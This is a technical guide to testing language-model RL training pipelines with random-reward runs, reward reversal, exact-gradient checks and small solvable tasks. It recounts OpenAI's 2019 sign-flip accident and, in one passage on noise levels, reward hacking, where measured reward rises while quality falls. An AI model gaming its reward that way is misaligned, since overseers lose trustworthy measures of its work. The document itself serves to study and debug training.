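The 21.4-point gain depends on a starting score of 49.4%, which comes from Qwen's default prompt. Shao and colleagues tried four other prompts on the untrained model and got scores between 55.8% and 68.8%. A paragraph of Latin placeholder text got the highest score, which their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, presents as a 19.4-point improvement.

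After training, the model scored about 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with true ones. Measured from the untrained model's 68.8% with its best prompt, the gains are 2.0 and 9.7 points, so random rewards achieve about a fifth of the true-reward gain instead of three quarters. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained models, because their prompts were not chosen in the same way. Still, Wu and colleagues removed the chat template and similarly concluded that much of the apparent gain only brings the model up to what it could already do without the template.

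Chandak, Goel and Prabhu use *Spurious Rewards* as the first case in their critique of baseline scores, and argue that RL should at least beat improvements that need no training, such as putting worked examples in the prompt. A test of a training pipeline should meet the same standard. If a better prompt alone can produce most of the gain, the benchmark score is weak evidence that the rewards affected the weights.

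### Running the control

If a fair coin flip sets each reward to 0 or 1, the training reward should average 0.5 whatever the policy writes. With 64 questions and 16 answers each, the batch average should stay within about 0.03 of 0.5 in 95% of batches. A trend in this curve means that the reward depends on the answers or that another term, such as a length bonus, is being added to it. The benchmark score comes from a real checker, so it may rise, fall or stay flat even when the pipeline is correct.

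A stricter test follows from a theorem in Mao and colleagues' paper. If training never uses the answer key, replacing the key changes nothing. A tester can run the same random-reward job twice with the same seeds, once with the real key and once with a scrambled one. If the software is deterministic, the final weights should be identical, and any difference would mean that the answer key is affecting training, perhaps through a filter that drops questions the policy always solves.

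Benchmark results need several seeds. When Mao and colleagues let the early mid-training checkpoint write its own answers, the mean gain over eight runs was 26.8 points, but most of it came from four runs that reached 59% to 77.5%. At that rate, a single run would miss the effect about half the time, and three runs would all miss it one time in eight. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points. Choosing the best run by its test score would bring back the information about correctness that the random rewards removed.

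The choice of model decides how much the control can reveal.

| Model and test | Gain with true rewards (points) | Gain with random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, early pre-training, synthetic arithmetic | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-2, end of pre-training, synthetic arithmetic | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 29.1 | 21.4 |

The early checkpoint is useless for this purpose because it learns from neither reward. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training is close to ideal, since a pipeline that lost its rewards would almost certainly fail to reach the expected score. With Qwen, the margin is only 7.7 points, which variation between seeds could hide. It is safer to use at least two model families and a test set written after the models' training data was collected, with problems easy enough for true rewards to work.

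A policy can therefore improve under random rewards even when the pipeline has no bug, so a gain under true rewards doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. The relevant measure is the difference between the two gains, over several seeds and with everything else equal. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as diagnostic controls for RL research in general.

Even a large difference from the random-reward run only shows that some of the reward information reaches the policy update. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A bug that corrupts a minority of rewards could therefore easily pass this check.

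The random run by itself is also a poor test of the drift that training-inference mismatch causes. As long as clipping is inactive, the average gradient is zero even when the engine and the trainer disagree, because the advantages are independent of the tokens. The run can't detect a sign error either, because swapping two equally likely rewards leaves their distribution unchanged.

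## What should happen when the reward is reversed?

In 2019 OpenAI accidentally reversed the reward while fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages of text in a style that human raters liked. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. OpenAI had instructed its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

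A tester can reverse the reward on purpose to check whether its sign reaches the weights, which coin-flip rewards can't show.

### Two signs, four outcomes

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the total reward that this training used:

$$R=r-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here r is the score from a reward model, π is the policy and ρ is the frozen reference model. The second term, averaged over the policy's answers, is β times the KL divergence from the reference.

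Flipping the signs of both the reward and the penalty once would give −r plus a bonus for moving away from the reference, which should produce gibberish. But OpenAI got fluent text. Most likely, one flip reversed all of R, including the penalty, and a second flip restored the penalty. The table lists the signs in the objective that the policy ends up maximising.

| Score | KL term | Expected result |
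|---|---|---|
| +r | −β KL | Fluent text that raters like, as intended |
| −r | −β KL | Fluent text of the kind raters score lowest |
| +r | +β KL | Gibberish, unless the score outweighs the bonus |
| −r | +β KL | Gibberish, again unless the score outweighs the bonus |

For example, suppose the reference model writes fluent positive text half the time, fluent negative text almost as often, and gibberish once in 10,000 samples. These texts score 1, −1 and 0, respectively. Let β be 0.15, the starting value in OpenAI's code according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). If the score is reversed but the penalty is unchanged, the best policy multiplies each text's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(−r/β). This expression is about 786 for negative text and 1 for gibberish, so the policy writes fluent negative text more than 99.99% of the time.

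If the penalty becomes a bonus, a policy that writes only gibberish earns 0.15 × log 10,000 = 1.38. A policy that writes only the fluent text with the better score earns 1 + 0.15 × log 2 = 1.10. Gibberish therefore earns more whichever sign the score has.

Anyone who reads a single sample will notice gibberish, and the KL chart would show it too. The fluent failure is harder to notice because the KL can stay in its normal range. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically to hold the KL near a target, which works equally well when the score is reversed. The raters saw the bad text but couldn't stop the run. OpenAI suggests letting every rater do so, just as any worker at a Toyota factory can pull a cord to halt the production line.

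Programmers can easily drop the minus sign on the KL penalty. Hugging Face's guide to the 2019 code writes the penalty as β times the log-ratio and adds it to the score. Code that copied this literally would reward drift from the reference. A check at step zero can't reveal the error when the run starts at the reference, but the isolated test of the KL penalty can.

### Reversing the reward on saved rollouts

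The most exact version of the test changes no weights. The tester saves one batch of rollouts, computes the step-zero gradient, replaces each reward r by 1 − r and computes the gradient again. In the running example, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become 0, 1, 1, 1. The mean moves from 0.25 to 0.75 and the standard deviation stays at 0.433, so

$$\hat A_i'=\frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\mathrm{mean}(r))}{\mathrm{std}(r)}=-\hat A_i$$

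The right answer's advantage becomes −1.732 and each wrong answer's becomes 0.577. Every token weight changes sign, so the reward part of the gradient must be exactly negated. In the one-parameter policy, it goes from −0.433 to 0.433.

Adding the two gradients cancels the reward part and leaves twice whatever else is in the loss. For example, if an entropy bonus contributes 0.05 to each gradient, the gradients are −0.383 and 0.483. Half their sum is the bonus, 0.05, and half their difference is the reward part, −0.433. With all non-reward terms turned off, the sum should be zero apart from rounding. A tester who wants a bit-for-bit match should use deterministic GPU kernels and reverse the reward with −r instead of 1 − r, because changing a sign never causes rounding.

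With PPO, replacing r with 1 − r doesn't negate the advantages, because the baseline network still predicts the old reward. Using −r negates them in the first batch if the baseline network starts out predicting zero, as it did in OpenAI's 2019 code. In later batches, the tester has to negate the network's predictions too.

If the gradient doesn't change, the loss is using some other copy of the reward, perhaps advantages computed and stored earlier. If it changes but isn't the exact opposite, some step treats good and bad answers differently. For instance, code that wrongly discards negative advantages would give a gradient of −0.325 with the original rewards and 0.108 with the reversed ones.

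Surprisingly, this test can't detect a sign error in the trainer. If the trainer multiplies every advantage by −1, the two gradients swap places and are still exact opposites. The tester also has to check that the step from the original rewards makes the right answer more likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the expected change for one answer considered alone, after a small step of size η:

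$$\log\pi_{\theta'}(o\mid q)-\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\approx\eta\,\hat A\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\rVert^2$$

The step size and the squared norm can't be negative, so the sign of the advantage alone determines the direction. The negation test doesn't detect wrong scales, wrong masks or advantages assigned to the wrong answers, because the same fault affects both gradients.

### Why the two runs stop being opposites

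The symmetry holds for the first gradient but not for later training. Suppose the first step moves z by 0.27, up in the ordinary run and down in the reversed one. In the ordinary run, the right answer's importance ratio becomes 1.216, which is outside the clipping band, so clipping removes its gradient. In the reversed run, the ratio becomes 0.811, which is still inside the band, so the right answer keeps its gradient.

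Once the policy leaves the reference, the KL penalty stops the two runs' updates from being exact opposites, because it pulls both policies back towards the reference. Adam can also break this symmetry on the first step if it has kept state from earlier training. If its running average equals the original gradient g, then at the default β1 of 0.9 a reversed gradient only lowers the average to 0.8g, so the weights still move in the original direction. The tester should therefore compare gradients before they reach the optimiser.

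Over a long run, new samples cause the largest difference. At a success rate of 25%, all four answers to a question are wrong 32% of the time. If the reversed run lowers the success rate to 5%, this rises to 81%. A group of four wrong answers has no reward gradient, so the reversed run slows down as it approaches complete failure.

### What a whole run should do

For a run of many updates, the prediction comes from a theory of noisy rewards by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They describe a checker by its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of right answers that it rewards, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that it rewards. The difference is

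$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

This is the same J that Gupta and Joshi use. It ranges from 1 for a perfect checker to −1 for a fully reversed one.

The direction of learning follows in a few steps. A right answer's expected reward exceeds a wrong answer's by J. Subtracting the group baseline leaves this gap unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ makes it J/σ. Let c be the policy's probability of a right answer. Raising z increases the log-probability of a right answer at a rate of 1 − c and changes that of a wrong one at a rate of −c, so the expected push on z is

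$$c(1-c)\,\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

In the running example, c is 0.25, J is 1 and σ is 0.433, which gives the familiar 0.433. Since c itself changes at a rate of c(1 − c) as z moves, its speed under a learning rate η is

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[c(1-c)\big]^2$$

When c is between 0 and 1, everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so correct answers become more common when J is positive. When J is zero, they have no tendency to become more or less common. When J is negative, they become rarer until the policy almost always fails.

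Rad and colleagues show that clipping doesn't change the direction of the update when the steps are small. A KL penalty does change where the policy ends up, because the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward. A run with the reward reversed and a strong penalty may therefore lose only a little accuracy, so it is better to set the penalty coefficient β to zero for this test.

One experiment tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. Unit tests scored each program, and some of the results were then flipped at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight answers per question and no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on its first attempt.

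| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Right programs rejected | Solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Accuracy moved in the directions the theory predicts, but the last drop was larger than expected. If every problem had the average success rate, the formula would have accuracy at J = −0.1 start falling less than a tenth as fast as it rose with clean rewards. Instead, the model lost almost all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer programs, which verl cut off and scored as zero, lowering J further. Breaking a program may also be easier than fixing one.

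The two settings with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. By the formula, the run that rejected right programs should start 2.3 times as fast as the run that accepted wrong ones. With eight answers per question, I calculate that it would start only about 1.25 times as fast, because most groups of eight would contain no reward. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result for how fast errors disappear late in training, but that result favours the run that did worse.

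Gupta and Joshi's survey doesn't include a test of a full reward reversal. Its closest experiment used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model uses to score answers. Negating the rubrics lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out lowered them much less.

### Why several noise levels are better than one flip

A reversed run that gets worse is only moderate evidence that the pipeline works, because runs also collapse for other reasons. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards. J was still 0.4, so the theory predicted slower learning rather than collapse.

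Running several noise levels helps to tell these cases apart. If the software flips each reward with probability f, J is 1 − 2f, so flip rates of 0, 25%, 50% and 75% give J values of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. As the flip rate increases, accuracy should fall if the pipeline is correct, stay about the same if the trainer never receives the rewards, and rise if the trainer reverses them. The run at J = 0 also serves as the random-reward control.

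Partial corruption is harder to detect. A bug that replaces half of the rewards with coin flips halves J at every level. The runs still rank in the right order, but the differences between them are smaller, and one could detect the bug only by comparing those differences with the ones from a pipeline known to work.

Real reward models also reverse some advantages even when the code has no bug. If an answer's score is close to the group average, a small error can turn a negative advantage into a positive one. Ono and colleagues assume that such errors often cause reward hacking, where the measured reward rises while quality falls. They reduce the weight of answers whose advantages would change sign after a small change to the reward model. This method beat the alternatives in most of their tests. Random flips in a noise test don't reproduce these errors, because the errors depend on what the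 answer contains.

### When wrong answers improve the score

The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* reports an apparent counterexample. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for wrong answers, and its MATH-500 score rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer gives the 24.1-point figure, but it still says that rewards negatively correlated with the right answer can help.

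They had the model answer each training question 64 times, took the most common answer as the label, and kept only the questions where that label was wrong. During training, an answer earned 1 if it matched the wrong label and 0 otherwise, so the reward was not 1 − r. For a group of ten with one right answer, four copies of the common wrong answer and five other wrong answers, the advantages are as follows.

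| Answers | True reward | Reversed reward | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right | 3.00 | −3.00 | −0.82 |
| 4 with the common wrong answer | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| 5 with other wrong answers | −0.33 | 0.33 | −0.82 |

The reversed advantages have a correlation of −1 with the true ones. For the incorrect label, the correlation is only −0.27, because that label penalises most of the wrong answers along with the right one. J is still negative, at −0.44, so the right answer to this question should become less common. But the theory assumes that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, whereas the mistakes here depend on which wrong answer the model gives.

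Shao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain. Many of the wrong labels are close to the truth, so the reward may reinforce reasoning that is mostly sound. The reward may also teach the model to put its answers in a form the checker can parse, since only those answers can match a label. Rewarding that format alone raised the score by 13.8 points. The model's habit of writing Python can't be the whole explanation, because the gain on MATH-500 persisted when they withheld the reward from answers containing Python.

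The effect also depends on the model. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found a large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but for Llama the training had little effect or did harm. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports that on the newer LiveMathBench, the same questions improved with correct, incorrect and random rewards, so those gains evidently didn't depend on the direction of the reward.

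None of this contradicts the gradient test, which compares two gradients from the same weights and answers. Reversing the reward negates the gradient, but that doesn't determine how a benchmark score will change after 300 steps. Even a true reversal could raise the score for a while if it happened to strengthen a useful habit. In a reversed run, the tester should therefore track the original reward on the training questions, which ought to fall as the reversed reward rises.

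As with random rewards, it helps to compare training runs with each other instead of with the untrained model. Shao and colleagues' model scored 5 points lower when trained on incorrect labels than when trained on true rewards. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training entirely on the model's own wrong answers lowered its MATH-500 score by 9 points. Both results show that correct labels are better, although the 24-point gain from incorrect labels seems to suggest they hardly matter.

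### Running the test safely

The gradient version should come first because the tester can discard both gradients without updating the model. A full reversed run should use a small model and a task where the worst possible answer is harmless, such as arithmetic, because reversing a reward model that penalises abuse or dangerous instructions would train the policy to produce them. With a pass-or-fail checker, the policy may just learn to write empty or malformed answers, since every failure earns the same reward.

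The run should stop automatically after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if the original reward falls by a preset amount. OpenAI's accident shows why a person watching the charts isn't enough. The tester should store the resulting weights separately from ordinary checkpoints, never release them, and delete them after the comparison. Putting the reversal in a separate wrapper around the reward function is also safer than adding a sign switch to the trainer, because a later code change could leave the switch on.

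## Can the pipeline master a small task it should be able to master?

The constant, random and reversed runs all use a deliberately wrong reward. A tester can also train with the true reward on a task that a correct pipeline is almost certain to master, and check that the pipeline masters it.

Failure on a hard benchmark is weak evidence of a bug, because correct pipelines often fail there too. Suppose one pipeline in five has a serious fault, and 90% of the faulty ones fail on any given task. If 60% of correct pipelines also fail on a hard benchmark, a failure there raises the chance of a fault only from 20% to 27%. If just 2% of correct pipelines fail on a small task, a failure there raises the chance to 92%. These rates are invented, but they show why the task should be easy enough that a correct pipeline almost never fails.

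Three sizes of task are useful: a choice of one token, a few prompts with a simple reward, and a filtered set of real problems.

### One token and an exact gradient

Suppose the policy answers with a single token, A, B or C, and its only weights are three logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5. The expected reward J is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, and its exact gradient for each logit is

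$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_v}=p_v\,(R_v-J)$$

For B this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The trainer estimates the same number from samples. Hugging Face's post on precision mismatch derives the rate at which a sampled token's log-probability changes with each logit. The rate is 1 − p for the token's own logit and −p for each of the others, where p is the probability of the token whose logit changes. With 0.4 as the baseline, a sampled A contributes 0.12 to B's gradient, a sampled B contributes 0.42, and a sampled C contributes −0.03. Weighted by the probability of sampling each token, these average 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.167.

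If the tester wants an error of 0.01 to be four standard errors, the number of samples is

$$n=\Big(\frac{4\times0.167}{0.01}\Big)^2\approx4{,}500$$

With 4,500 samples, a correct pipeline would miss by more than 0.01 about once in 16,000 attempts. The gradients for A and C are less noisy, so 4,500 samples are enough for them too. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many samples. Without a baseline, even a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 19,000 samples.

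However, even a correctly implemented GRPO trainer should not match the exact gradient. The table gives the expected values for groups of four.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −0.200 | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| With a group baseline | −0.150 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| Also divided by the standard deviation | −0.384 | 0.322 | 0.061 |

The group average includes the answer's own reward, which multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G, as Marek and Ryabinin note. With four answers, the gradient is 25% too small, and a tester who didn't know about this factor could easily mistake it for a bug. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the gradient's direction. C's gradient is three times its exact value, while those of A and B are less than twice theirs. The last row comes from enumerating all 81 possible groups of four, using a standard deviation that divides by four. A tester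 can compare the trainer's gradient with that row or switch off the division by the standard deviation.

Bugs are easy to see at this scale. With a group baseline and no division, a reversed sign changes B's gradient from 0.135 to −0.135. If each answer gets the reward of its neighbour in the group, B's gradient becomes −0.045.

A handmade batch removes the noise. Five copies of A, three of B and two of C match the probabilities exactly, so with a group baseline and no division, the trainer should return −0.2, 0.18 and 0.02, apart from rounding. (The gradient of the loss has the opposite signs.) If this batch passes and sampled batches fail, the fault is probably in the sampling or the transfer of rollouts to the trainer.

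The same comparison works on a full language model. Hugging Face's test model, Qwen3-0.6B, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, and one forward pass gives the probability of each. The tester can score each token as a complete answer, add up probability times reward to get J, and compute the gradient of J by automatic differentiation. The calculation uses no advantages, importance ratios or loss mask, so it is unlikely to share a bug with the trainer. It can't test how the trainer averages over answers of different lengths, but allowing answers of one or two tokens from a short list would test that too.

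### A few prompts and a simple reward

The next size of task uses the real rollout engine and real text. Hugging Face found phantom clipping with such a task when it first tested a new asynchronous GRPO trainer for TRL by training a model to give short answers. Each answer's reward was minus its length in tokens, so the best policy was to stop immediately, but the default configuration hadn't learned to do so after 100 steps.

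| Trainer's stored weights | Trainer's arithmetic | Engine's arithmetic | Learning rate | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| 32-bit | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 32-bit | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |

Hugging Face repeated the experiment with TRL's older synchronous trainer and saw the same pattern, so the new code wasn't the cause. The post attributes the pattern to a precision mismatch combined with a low learning rate. That fits the first row but not the fifth, where the precisions match. A more likely cause there is that the updates are too small for the precision of the stored weights. In BF16, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1, so a step of a millionth leaves all but the smallest weights unchanged.

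*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* uses an even smaller dataset, a single maths problem copied 128 times to fill each batch, with eight answers sampled per copy. Training accuracy approached 100% before step 100. The solution is a wind speed, and the last step in calculating it is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of samples and 12.8 in only 6.3%.

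That small error in the answer key makes this an unusually good pipeline test. A model that merely became more confident, or better at arithmetic, would move towards 12.7. Moving to 12.8 requires information that only the reward supplies. A tester can do the same by choosing an arbitrary answer that the model occasionally gives and rewarding only that answer. Accuracy on the training problem is a better measure for this test than the benchmark score, which kept rising after that accuracy had saturated. The same experiments showed that an entropy bonus can raise the benchmark score with no reward at all.

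Many 2026 guides start with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers arithmetically to reach a target. *GRPO, SFT, and teaching reasoning through arithmetic* (2026) gives the example of making 71 from 67, 69 and 69, where one solution is 69 + 69 − 67. The puzzle takes some trial and error to solve, and a program can easily check the answer. Marek and Ryabinin use it to compare corrections for mismatch on small Qwen3 models. *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models* (Tattersall, 2026) instead uses multi-digit multiplication, which is just as easy to check.

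Countdown runs can fail even when the update is correct. In Verma's first attempt, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer, so none earned a proper score. With a limit of 1,024, only about 3% of answers were cut off and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

The run in *getting cot to emerge on toy tasks* (2026) had the same 256-token limit, but its failure was harder to recognise. Its reward rose to about 0.3 and stayed there while the answers got shorter. The author suspects the limit, because a quick wrong answer safely earned 0.1, while working through the puzzle risked running out of tokens before answering. If so, the update probably worked, and the policy learned what the reward and the limit favoured. Swift's *Complete GRPO Experiment Process* also combines format and accuracy rewards on Countdown. For a pipeline test, it is better to use one reward, or at least to plot the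 two separately, because a rising total may come entirely from the format reward.

### Rewards have to differ within a group

As in the constant-reward run, a group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong gives GRPO no gradient. When the policy solves a problem with probability c, the share of such groups is

$$c^G+(1-c)^G$$

With eight answers per group, the share of groups without a gradient is 92% at a success rate of 1%, 66% at 5%, 17% at 20%, and under 1% at 50%. The formula is symmetrical, so the share is also 66% at a success rate of 95%. Progress therefore slows as the policy approaches a perfect score, which is a good reason to set the pass mark a little below 100%.

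*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the all-wrong case as especially severe when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. A starter task should therefore be one the model already gets right some of the time. Verma recommends logging the shares of all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because a high share of all-right groups means the task is too easy, while a high share of all-wrong groups means it is too hard.

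The formula can also reveal a fault in the sampler. Suppose the policy solves a prompt in half of all samples, yet every group of eight answers is either all right or all wrong. If the answers were independent, a group would come out that way less than 1% of the time. The engine is probably producing eight copies of one answer, for instance because each request uses the same random seed.

### The test with 1,460 solvable problems

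Qi and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind for their study of FP16. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, write 40 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset, and kept the problems it got right between 20% and 80% of the time. That left 1,460 problems, on which a reliable algorithm should in principle reach 100% accuracy. An algorithm passes if its training accuracy settles above a high threshold such as 95%.

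They ran several algorithms in two frameworks, verl and Oat, with 64 problems per batch and eight answers to each.

| Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO in BF16 | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| The same, with capped token-level importance sampling | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | Collapsed |
| The same, but discarding answers with a large whole-answer ratio | 95% | Stable but slow |
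| FP16 in both programs | About 99% | Stable |

Qi and colleagues say that passing the test doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but they treat failing as a strong sign of an unsuitable algorithm. In their own results, however, plain GRPO peaked 11 points higher in Oat than in verl, and the differences between algorithms almost vanished with FP16. They also had to fix a bug in verl's version of the algorithm before they could run the comparison. So a failure shows that something is wrong with the combination of algorithm, software and number format, but not which of the three is at fault.

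The pass mark also depends on the setup. The dataset's Hugging Face card, posted by the user QPHutu, gives 95% for BF16 and 98% for FP16, for this one model with a context of 8,000 tokens. The lower BF16 mark allows for part of the mismatch that the test detects well.

Each model needs its own problem set and passing threshold. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the VeXact paper, trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same 1,460 problems. Its run without mismatch reached a reward of about 0.93, which would count as a failure under the original rule. Nobody had filtered the problems for Qwen3-1.7B, so some may have been too hard for it. The comparison between engines was still informative because both runs used the same problems.

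A test this small takes so little compute that a failure can be investigated by experiment. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the original model and problems to find out which updates cause collapse. They added one rule to an unstable method, blocking an update if it came from a wrong answer and the sampled token's probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. This stabilised training, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. When the threshold was raised to 0.8, training still collapsed.

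### Tracing a failed run

When the reward is flat, Verma advises checking three things before changing the algorithm: whether answers finish, whether the reward function finds the answer in the text, and whether there is variation within each group. These are the first three steps below, and the remaining steps use checks from earlier sections.

1. Read some rollouts. If most stop at the length limit, raise it.
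2. Score a few known right and wrong answers, in the format that the model actually uses. If a right answer scores zero, fix the parser.
3. Compare the share of groups without a gradient with the formula. If nearly all are entirely wrong, choose an easier task.
4. Compare the trainer's weights before and after ten updates. If they are identical although groups vary, look for a learning rate of zero, an empty loss mask, or updates too small for the number format.
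5. Load the trainer's weights into a fresh engine and test it on the training prompts. If it does much better than the engine in the run, the new weights aren't arriving.
6. If the reward falls from the start, check the sign and the order of the advantages. If it rises and then collapses, repeat the run with matched precision or a matched engine.
7. If the cause is still unclear, run the one-token test through the same loss code. A wrong gradient there narrows the search to a few lines.

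After the run that spent 156 steps at a reward of zero, Verma also recommends setting a stopping rule before launch. If the first few steps produce no reward and no mixed groups, more steps are unlikely to help.

### How a faulty pipeline can pass

In Hugging Face's length test, the mismatch that blocked learning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ was still there at 10⁻⁵, but the run converged anyway. Raising the learning rate until a small task works can therefore hide the problem that the task was meant to find. The test should use the same learning rate and precision as the real training run.

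A low pass mark or an early stop can also let a run pass even though it would later collapse. Plain GRPO in Oat reached 84% before it collapsed, so it would have passed a test that stopped at 80%. The run should continue for some time after it reaches the pass mark.

Faults that only slow learning are harder to catch, because an inefficient trainer can still master a small task. A trainer with DeepSpeed's micro-batch bug, for instance, may well reach 95%. The number of steps it takes is therefore more informative than whether it passes. If five runs of a trusted version need between 38 and 46 steps and the new version needs 70, something has probably changed for the worse, although both versions pass. Where no trusted version exists, the exact-gradient test is a better guide, because it compares the result with a known answer rather than with another pipeline's learning speed.

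## Did the update move probabilities the way the reward asked?

The most direct check uses a single update, whereas a run on a small task tests many together. The tester saves a batch of rollouts with their rewards, records the trainer's log-probability for every sampled token, takes one optimiser step and recomputes the log-probabilities of the same tokens. The update should have raised the probability of most tokens with a positive advantage and lowered it for most tokens with a negative advantage.

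The tester should recalculate the advantages from the saved rewards, without using the trainer's own record of them. If the trainer reverses every sign, that record is reversed too, so a comparison with it would pass.

Even a correct update moves some tokens the wrong way, so the tester needs to know what to expect.

### Predicting the change

Let g_j be the gradient of token j's log-probability and w_j its token weight. A plain gradient step with learning rate η changes the model's weights by η times the sum of all w_j g_j. For a small step, the log-probability of token k then changes by

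$$\Delta_k\approx\eta\sum_j w_j\,\langle g_k,g_j\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product of two gradients, which is found by multiplying their entries for each weight and adding up the products. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) derives a formula of this kind for every possible next token, with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate.

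The term with j = k is the effect Ono and colleagues describe for one answer considered alone, and it always has the same sign as the token's own advantage. The other terms come from the rest of the batch and can have either sign.

These other terms are usually too large to ignore. In the model's last layer, the overlap is proportional to the similarity of the internal features at the two positions. Tomihari compared features from different samples and found an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means the features point in the same direction.

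A right and a wrong answer to the same question may begin with the same token. That token has a single probability, which can't rise for one answer and fall for the other. If all four answers in the running example share their first ten tokens, the probabilities of at least 10 of the 400 tokens must move against their advantage, unless the shared probabilities don't change.

### A correct update that lowers a right answer

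Suppose the word "so" appears once in each of the four answers, in different contexts, and a single weight z controls its log-odds in all of them. The policy gave the word a probability of 0.9 in the right answer and 0.4 in each wrong one. Raising z increases the log-probability at a rate of one minus the probability, which is 0.1 for the right answer and 0.6 for the wrong ones. Counting only these four tokens, with a token weight of a quarter of the advantage, the push on z is

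$$\tfrac14\big[1.732\times0.1-3\times0.577\times0.6\big]=-0.217$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, z falls by 0.0217.

| Answer | Advantage | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.732 | −0.0022 |
| Each wrong one | −0.577 | −0.0130 |

The word becomes less likely in the right answer even though its advantage is positive and there is no bug. The wrong answers have larger gradients because the word was less probable there, and they outnumber the right answer. The right answer still gains relative to the wrong ones because it falls only a sixth as much.

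### Likelihood displacement

Researchers first studied likelihood displacement in DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) defines it as a fall in the log-probability of preferred answers while the loss steadily improves. It can happen with one prompt and single-token answers. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both preferred and rejected answers became much less likely on both training and test data.

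DPO often uses answers written by other models, so these results may not carry over to a policy that learns from its own answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues tested GRPO directly in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025). They sampled eight answers per maths question, made one update, measured the average change in the log-probability of the right answers, and reset the weights before the next question. The average log-probability barely rose for some questions and fell for others, including a significant share of the questions tested with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

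A second version set all negative advantages to zero, and the probability of the right answers then rose much more. So the wrong answers were mostly responsible for the smaller rise in the first version, especially those that were nearly right or had the right result in the wrong format. But full training without negative advantages lowered average benchmark performance by 1.3%, so a larger rise in the right answers' probability doesn't guarantee a better model.

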